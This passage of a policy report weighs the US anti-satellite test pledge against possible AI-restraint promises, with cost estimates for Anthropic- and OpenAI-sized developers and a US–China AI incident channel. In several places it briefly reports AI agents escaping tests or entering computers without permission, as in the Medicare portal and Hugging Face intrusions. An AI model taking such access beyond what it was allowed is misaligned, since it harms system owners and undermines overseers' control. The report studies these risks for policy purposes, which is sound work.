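The Federation's argument is more convincing for a state that has already destroyed a satellite. The Federation points out that the United States would almost certainly not have made its promise if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites, but the United States had by then destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008. Since 2007, the United States, China, Russia and India have each destroyed no more than one satellite. The promise would now probably do little to weaken China, Russia or India militarily,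 so they must have other reasons for refusing it.

A broader promise could require countries to give up more. The Federation suggests covering all tests that create debris, including tests of co-orbital weapons. The United States might object, because the orbital interceptors it plans for Golden Dome could also attack satellites.

### Who profits and who is exposed

Satellite operators earn nothing from a missile test and may lose a spacecraft to its debris. In 2021 the International Space Station had to avoid a fragment from China's 2007 test, according to Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban*. Payload also reports that 26 companies from nine countries, including satellite operators, launch companies and firms working on space stations, signed a statement led by the Secure World Foundation. The companies praised governments for renouncing destructive tests and argued that deliberately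 destroying objects in orbit threatens the industry's growth.

The Secure World Foundation's *Strengthening Space and National Security* reports that the statement had 52 signatories from 16 countries by January 2025, including 21 American companies. These signatures show that an organised industry had a commercial reason to support the promise, but because signing requires almost nothing of a company, they do not show how hard any of them would lobby.

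In AI, the best-organised companies profit from the technology that a promise of restraint would limit. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven technology companies separately agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) names them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, and notes that several could also sell more chips and cloud services if Anthropic expands.

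The businesses exposed to AI's harms have much less in common than satellite operators, who share the same orbits and can all see the same debris. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and an attack using an open model could reach anyone with an outdated browser. Each business has only a small chance of serious damage, and many also save money by using AI, so they have less reason to organise than satellite operators do.

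Developers bear some of the harm themselves. In its prospectus, the document it had to publish for investors, Anthropic warns of legal claims and damage to its reputation. But *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company also warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. If the damage exceeded the developer's insurance and resources combined, the victims would bear the rest.

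### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's revenue figures come from a filing with the American financial regulator. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for July to September 2026 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for OpenAI's revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report from another unnamed source for OpenAI's operating loss.

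| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Growth from the previous quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion, at the share sale | $1.25 trillion, in a funding round (press reports) |

The two revenue figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

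OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, but that figure now looks wrong or out of date.

Anthropic's investors and suppliers are betting on much larger sales. The company raised about $79 billion before fees in its public offering. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that Anthropic can cancel one large lease from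 2027 with 90 days' notice, but must pay for other contracts whether or not it uses the computers.

A long halt to training would put much of this investment at risk. Developers could keep selling their existing models, but these become outdated quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If every developer stopped training, customers would have no newer model to switch to, but competition would probably still force prices down. Narrower limits would affect only part of the business, so total revenue is a poor guide to the cost of any one limit.

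### Sealing tests and withholding one function

No developer has published what each limit would cost. The estimates below are this report's own illustrations for a developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, about the size of Anthropic.

Sealing hacking tests would cost developers almost no revenue, because they do not sell the tests. It would mainly take staff and computing. Hiring 100 extra engineers to build and attack the sandboxes, at $1 million a year each, would cost $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of annual revenue. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past incidents. At that rate, 200 days of searching would cost more than employing those engineers for a year, so better seals could save money if they prevented another such search.

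Lost time could be a greater burden. Developers already stopped some training and testing for days or weeks after the incidents of 2026. Waiting for an independent team to approve each restart could make such halts longer. A cautious developer might also delay a release because its sealed tests had left an important question unresolved.

A developer that withheld one function would lose the revenue from it, plus any other business that customers took elsewhere. Anthropic charges mostly by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so customers who lose one function can keep paying for the others. Suppose advanced hacking work brings in 1 percent of the developer's revenue, or $170 million a quarter. If vetted security companies account for three-quarters of that and keep their access, the direct loss is about $42 million a quarter. OpenAI accepted this kind of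 cost when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group.

The cost of restraint depends heavily on which function a developer gives up. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at $2.5 billion and growing. A promise to withhold programming help would therefore threaten one of the company's main products. Developers will find it much easier to renounce a dangerous function if few customers pay for it.

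### A month's delay

The same developer earns about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose a new model would add 10 percent, or $570 million, in its first month. This is a fairly high estimate, since Anthropic grew 47 percent in a quarter, or about 14 percent a month, from all causes.

If the developer releases the model a month late, some customers will wait and buy the same extra work a month later, which only postpones that revenue. The developer will lose the revenue from customers who take the work to a rival. The table assumes that 20 percent of the extra revenue goes to a rival in every case except the first.

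| What happens during the delay | Revenue postponed | Revenue lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer waits, so all customers do too | $570 million | None |
| Customers who leave return after a month | $456 million | $114 million |
| Half of the lost revenue stays with the rival for 11 more months | $456 million | $741 million |
| The rival also takes 5 percent of existing revenue for a year | $456 million | About $4.2 billion |

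Postponing revenue costs the developer little if it loses no customers. If its cost of capital is 10 percent a year, receiving $570 million one month late costs it about $5 million. Losing customers costs much more. The lost revenue is about 1 percent of a year's sales in the third case and about 6 percent in the last, where nearly all of it would have come from customers who were already paying before the delay.

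The last two cases depend on how easily customers can leave. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many of Anthropic's customers have no long contract and could stop spending at any time. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) says the company warned that customers could switch to cheaper or open models. PitchBook, however, argues that companies do not easily replace a tool they have built into their own software, even though it estimates that a lead on public tests loses half its value in six to twelve months. If PitchBook is right, a one-month delay would probably cost closer to $100 million than $4 billion.

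The table shows revenue, and the developer's profit would fall by less than that if it could use the spare computers for something else. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. The developer would owe its lease payments with or without a delay, so they are not an extra cost. The table also assumes that customers who wait eventually buy all the work they postponed, but some might manage with the older model and never buy it.

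Developers have already accepted delays of about this length. Anthropic postponed training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but did not estimate the loss.

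OpenAI's recent results are weak evidence of the cost of a longer delay. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months, and its quarterly performance ran nearly 20 percent below its projections. Shelving the model may have contributed, but OpenAI had also cut prices sharply and was competing with a new Claude model, so the shortfall isn't a reliable measure of the cost of restraint.

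### Forgoing open weights

Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would give up little by promising not to publish dangerous weights, and the promise might even help them by removing cheap competitors. Their support for it would therefore be weak evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices for safety.

An open developer would give up more, since free weights attract users who would otherwise choose a better-known model. It could still sell access to the withheld model and release the weights of less dangerous ones, so its loss would depend on how many users wanted the weights themselves.

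Users would also pay more if they lost access to open models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of spending, according to Yeni Şafak. At those prices, users who moved from open models to Claude would see their bills at least roughly double, and probably rise a good deal more, because OpenAI and Google took part of the remaining spending. These figures cover only one platform, and Claude may do some tasks well enough to justify the higher price. A ban on publishing only the most dangerous models would affect far fewer users, at least until the models they relied on became outdated.

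### Limiting automated research

Limits on automated research could be cheap if they require a person's approval, or extremely expensive if they restrict how much work AI may do. One limit of the first kind is a promise that a named employee must approve each large training run. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's computing leases will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If all those computers sat idle for two days awaiting a signature, the lost time would be worth about $207 million. If other work recovered 85 percent of that value, as it did on OpenAI's idle chips in August, the cost would be about $31 million.

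Frontier training runs are rare, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that one can take weeks or months, so a two-day wait for approval would add little. The burden would grow if the approver often said no, or if the developer had to ask permission for thousands of small experiments.

A ceiling on AI's share of research would be a far greater burden. According to Anthropic's filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic's 5,300 employees could not quickly take over that work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator thezvi concludes that the company's core business plan is for AI systems to improve their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

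Suppose a ceiling slowed research by a quarter. Work that now takes 12 months would take 16, a delay of four months. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on general ability, so a developer that accepted the ceiling alone could lose its whole lead over free competitors in about 16 months.

The prospectus also gives a reason to accept some of that cost. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports its warning that using AI to speed up research may advance models' capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures for them. Slower research would give Anthropic more time to develop those measures, but only if it did not use that time to catch up with rivals.

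### Acting alone and acting together

The table compares the limits when one developer adopts them and when every rival does.

| Limit | Cost to a developer acting alone | Cost if every rival does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Seal hacking tests | About $100 million a year | The same |
| Withhold advanced hacking help | About $42 million a quarter, plus business that customers take elsewhere | About $42 million a quarter |
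| Delay one release by a month | $114 million to $4.2 billion in lost revenue | About $5 million for late payment |
| Withhold dangerous open weights | Little for a closed developer, possibly much for an open one | Less lost business for open developers, but higher prices for users |
| Approve each large training run | $31 million to $207 million for a two-day wait | The same |
| Slow automated research by a quarter | Four months of progress for every 16 worked | Slower progress, but no loss of position |

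Precautions within a company cost about the same whatever its rivals do, so a developer could adopt them alone without much risk to its business. Delays and slower research hurt each developer much less when others accept them too, although customers must still wait for better tools. This helps explain why Anthropic, which once promised to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, now wants limits on the pace of development to bind the whole industry.

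## Would rivals follow whoever went first?

Before delaying a release, a developer would want to know whether its rivals are likely to do the same. The promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests is a recent case in which a leading power, the United States, went first. By January 2025, 37 other states had made the same promise, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite.

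### The states that followed

From the start, American officials invited other countries to join. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), the State Department said that many parties could verify the commitment and attribute a breach. Canada joined in May 2022. Payload lists New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland as the next to join, followed by Australia, the ninth country to make the commitment.

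In *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, Sooi (2023) tried to explain why some states joined and others did not. Over eight weeks, Sooi studied official statements, interviewed representatives or experts from Canada, China, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and three unnamed states, and received written answers from Nigeria. Nobody from a state that had abstained on the UN resolution was available, so the evidence on India comes from its public statements.

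Sooi's mid-2023 list of questions mentions 13 countries that had joined the United States' pledge. By October there were 36, mainly because the European Union's member states made a joint commitment. Only one more country joined in the next fifteen months. All the pledges up to October 2023 came from Western states and their allies.

Audrey Schaffer, then director for space policy at the US National Security Council, argued that even states with no plans for such a missile should make the promise, because a norm needs a critical mass of supporters. The Philippine interviewee thought the states that had the weapon should be the ones to renounce it. The condition given earlier, *b* < *h* + *p*(*s* + *r*), helps distinguish these views. A pledge from a state without a missile adds nothing to *r*, the value of others' restraint, because that state was never going to test. But it may raise *s*,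 the penalty for a breach, because one more government could condemn the breach without hypocrisy.

More than a hundred states voted for the UN resolution but had not made the pledge. South Africa's representative told Sooi that a pledge requires technical and legal advice that many developing countries lack. Some of these countries also resent being asked to renounce an ability that richer states already have. A delegate from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries outside the major military alliances, said diplomats often receive little guidance from their own space agencies. Without it, they follow the bloc's position, and a pledge could look like siding with Washington.

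The United States overcame much of this reluctance for a single vote. It held briefings on debris and accepted so many suggested changes that, according to one interviewee, other countries found it hard to refuse. After one member of the movement spoke in favour, the bloc no longer opposed the resolution by default. A pledge is harder to obtain than a vote because each government has to decide to make one.

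A promise about AI could spread just as unevenly. The governments that Schwab and colleagues studied host none of the leading developers. They could all renounce dangerous tests of their own without changing what those developers do, though they could still restrict what the developers sell in their markets.

### Why China, Russia and India stayed out

In a joint statement with five other governments, China and Russia called the promise "a step in the right direction" but insufficient. They objected that it covers only one kind of test and is not legally binding. India, which abstained, had similar objections.

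China, Russia, Cuba and Iran also argued that the promise was unfair because the United States had already proved its missile and would keep it, while denying other states a proven weapon to deter attack. Sooi points out that the promise still allows flight tests and near misses, which could deter an enemy just as well. The argument is also a poor explanation for China's and Russia's refusal, because both had already destroyed satellites.

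A Chinese expert gave Sooi a more convincing reason for refusing the promise. A state that has destroyed one satellite has no technical need to destroy another, but it might do so in a severe crisis to show its resolve. Refusing keeps that option open and does not mean the state is planning a test. The expert suspected the United States of trying to take the option away from others while keeping it for itself, since it could describe destroying a satellite as a safety measure, as it did in 2008.

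Russia's reasons had more to do with the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces were relying on commercial satellites, and Russian officials had said these might become legitimate targets. A Russian expert told Sooi that supporting the resolution would have seemed illogical after such threats, although the expert doubted Russia wanted to use the missiles. The expert also asked whether other countries would be ready to distinguish anti-satellite tests from missile-defence tests, and complained that they ask for Russia's support without addressing its concerns. Before the full-scale invasion, the expert had seen signs that Russia might agree to start with norms and work towards a treaty.

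India seemed the easiest of the three to persuade. It was open to non-binding measures, and the Russian expert thought India might vote in favour next time because it wanted to join American space projects. By January 2025 it had still not made the pledge.

The complaint that the promise was too narrow cannot fully explain the votes against it. Brazil also wanted broader rules, but it supported both the American resolution and a rival proposal against being the first to place weapons in space. It argued that partial commitments can lead to fuller ones. Foreign representatives told Sooi that China and Russia had stayed out mainly for political reasons. These are the opinions of a few people, some anonymous, but they suggest that a better-worded promise might still have failed because it came from Washington.

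### Did Washington give something away?

In Global Security Review's *Two Years After the ASAT Test Ban*, the space lawyer Michael Listner argues that the United States got nothing for its concession. A negotiator would normally have traded American restraint for Chinese and Russian restraint. Listner says Washington instead taught both rivals to wait for further concessions. He also expects them to claim that American missile-defence tests break the promise. The promise does not cover interceptions of dummy warheads, but such accusations could still create pressure to stop the tests.

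Listner accepts that the United States does not need destructive tests to know that its missiles work. He thinks recent interceptions were demonstrations meant to impress others, and that Washington gave up the freedom to stage one. The Chinese expert wanted to keep the same freedom. They disagree about which government benefits from the promise, but both think that making it means giving up something of strategic value.

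A reader whom Listner addresses as Mr. Loverro replied that the United States gave up almost nothing by making the promise. It had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it can still test sensors and guidance without making lasting debris. He wrote that in return it regained the lead in space diplomacy. He also claimed that China and India had in effect accepted the promise, since neither had repeated its test. Listner answered that this doesn't show they agreed to it, because neither had a reason to test again.

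Loverro has the better argument about what the United States gave up, and Listner about what the rivals' silence means. The promise did help the United States diplomatically for a time. The Stimson Center recalls that the United States had opposed the Russian and Chinese treaty without offering an alternative, which often left it on the defensive in UN votes. The promise gave it a proposal that 155 states supported. By late 2025, however, the United States was one of only two or three states voting against other space resolutions, so it had lost much of the goodwill gained by going first.

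The United States could also have made its promise easier for rivals to accept by acknowledging its own past tests. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the American announcement mentioned Chinese and Russian tests but left out those by the United States and India. It recommends naming every state that has carried out such tests, because selective blame deepens existing divisions. The Chinese expert also objected to the moral tone of dividing behaviour into "responsible" and "irresponsible". Several AI developers have had accidents of their own, and one that went first could avoid this problem by beginning its announcement with them.

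### How sure must the first mover be?

Going first was a reasonable gamble for the United States because it lost little when its main rivals refused. An AI developer may lose much more. Suppose it is considering a one-month delay for safety work that it values at *B*. It loses *A* if its rivals do not delay too, and a smaller amount *T* if they do. If *q* is the chance that they follow, going first pays when

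(1 − *q*)*A* + *qT* < *B*, or equivalently *q* > (*A* − *B*)/(*A* − *T*)

In the table, *A* and *T* come from the earlier estimates for a one-month delay, with *T* at $5 million. The $200 million value for *B* is an assumption.

| Loss if rivals do not follow, *A* | Chance of being followed that the developer needs |
|---|---|
| $114 million | None, since the delay pays anyway |
| $741 million | 74% |
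| $4.2 billion | 95% |

The $200 million value is invented, and the losses are measured as revenue, which overstates lost profit. If rivals' restraint also made the developer safer, it could justify going first with a lower chance of being followed. Even so, few developers could be 74 percent sure that their competitors would follow, let alone 95 percent.

A developer in the lower two rows could instead promise to delay only if named rivals do the same. That removes most of the risk of acting alone. But each developer then needs to know whether the others are delaying, and outsiders can check very few AI promises now. A condition also gives every participant a veto. The United States' promise on missile tests would not have taken effect if it had depended on China and Russia making the same one.

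### Promises between AI companies

Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company that expects its rivals to continue development has good commercial reasons to drop such a promise. Anthropic's change also makes other companies' promises weaker evidence of what they will do, since a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

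When Anthropic made a less demanding promise in September 2026, to embed outside evaluators in the company, OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. Both companies have since given outsiders more access, Anthropic for METR's November assessment and OpenAI through its agreements with four evaluators. These are steps towards the promise, but neither a single assessment nor a signed agreement proves that evaluators have a permanent place inside either company. An embedded evaluator should be able to follow the work as it happens and choose what to examine.

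OpenAI had good reasons to follow. The burden of outside evaluation is about the same whatever a company's rivals do, and after the Hugging Face intrusion a refusal would have looked bad. The two companies also answer to the same government and compete for many of the same customers. In these respects, OpenAI's response resembles Canada's in 2022 more than it would resemble a decision by China to join.

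Developers with different interests are harder cases. Z.ai, for instance, attracts users by publishing its models' weights, so a promise to withhold dangerous models would threaten that strategy. As a Chinese company, it would also have reason to fear that an American evaluator might pass Z.ai's methods to American competitors or intelligence agencies.

The number of companies that sign a promise is a poor measure of its effect. Signatures from a hundred companies that were never going to publish dangerous weights would achieve less than restraint by the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone.

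### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at the first, in Beijing in May, the two countries were planning a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance".

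In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to open a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement did not commit either country to stop doing anything. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

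On 10 November Bessent described a wider dialogue in which the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping them under human control, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue. He expected the next summit, in Shenzhen, to advance it.

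Meanwhile, the competition continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump saw regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI.

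Bessent then announced a more specific result, which he described in a television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, the agreement goes further than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in different ways, saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

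The first description could rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second would allow thousands of such drones if a general had ordered the operation. The second is probably closer to what the United States would accept, because in Geneva that same week it was opposing talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Xi's own words were more general. According to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

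On AI, the United States and China have partly swapped the positions they held on anti-satellite missile tests. In 2022 the United States proposed a limit on the tests, which China criticized. When AI came up in Shenzhen, Xi asked for cooperation on safety while Trump warned against regulation. If China now made the first promise on AI, American officials might be as suspicious of it as Chinese officials were of the promise on missile tests.

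### Would China see a limit as a trap?

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American limits on AI capability as a trap, and their suspicion has an obvious basis. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and supports tight controls on chips. A freeze on capability would hold China in second place. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

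Rewording an AI proposal as a limit on an act would remove one reason for suspicion, since China would remain free to catch up, but it would not remove the underlying distrust. The promise on missile tests let every country keep its missiles, and the Chinese expert still described it to Sooi as a tool for limiting other countries' strategic options.

A proposal would have a better chance if it applied equally to what the United States and China do now, as human control of nuclear launches did. A promise to test AI agents' hacking abilities only in sealed-off systems might too, because agents that escape from a laboratory in either country could damage both. A promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models would fall mainly on Chinese developers, as long as the leading American companies keep their best models closed. China might reasonably ask the United States to give up something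 in return, such as part of its chip controls.

An American promise could still be useful if China never joined. Sealed tests would protect Americans from their own companies' agents, and allied governments could apply the same rule to companies in their countries. The promise would also give the United States a standard for judging a Chinese accident. But it would do little about dangers that a single reckless laboratory outside the agreement, in China or elsewhere, could cause alone.

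### From a warning channel to a promise

The incident channel requires less of both governments than any of these limits, since neither has to stop doing anything, but it still needs a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and might need technical staff to run the channel.

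The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She said both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

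Agreeing on a threshold for reporting would help governments write a pledge. Triolo's trigger is almost the same as the test suggested earlier for hacking exercises, which is whether an agent got into someone's computers without their consent. Once two governments agree that such an event is serious enough to report, they have a shared definition of the harm and could promise to require precautions against it. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings and reveal less, but it would miss cases like the Medicare portal, where an agent got in but apparently did no serious damage.

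Washington and Beijing can use a direct line to share only what they already know. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only after 84 days, when OpenAI reported it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could not have used the line to warn Beijing until OpenAI told them about the intrusion. A deadline for companies to report to their own government is therefore more urgent than the line.

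Governments may also decide not to use the channel. A government that sends a warning reveals which of its rival's systems are vulnerable and what its own agents can do. The rival may not believe that the intrusion was an accident, and a state could blame its own deliberate spying on a runaway agent. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could begin with incidents that are already public, which would give away little and show whether each side answers the other's questions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested a similarly modest start, with each country explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

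In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and about six weeks later they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. This precedent is encouraging but proves little, because talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have produced both agreements.

A first joint promise could cover the warnings: "Each government will tell the other within three days of learning that an AI agent from its territory has entered a computer in the other's without permission." Neither side would have to slow its research, and a country that suffered an intrusion could sometimes check from its own records whether the other had warned it. If both governments kept this promise through a few embarrassing cases, each would have some evidence that the other could keep a more demanding one. Trump and Xi are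 due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
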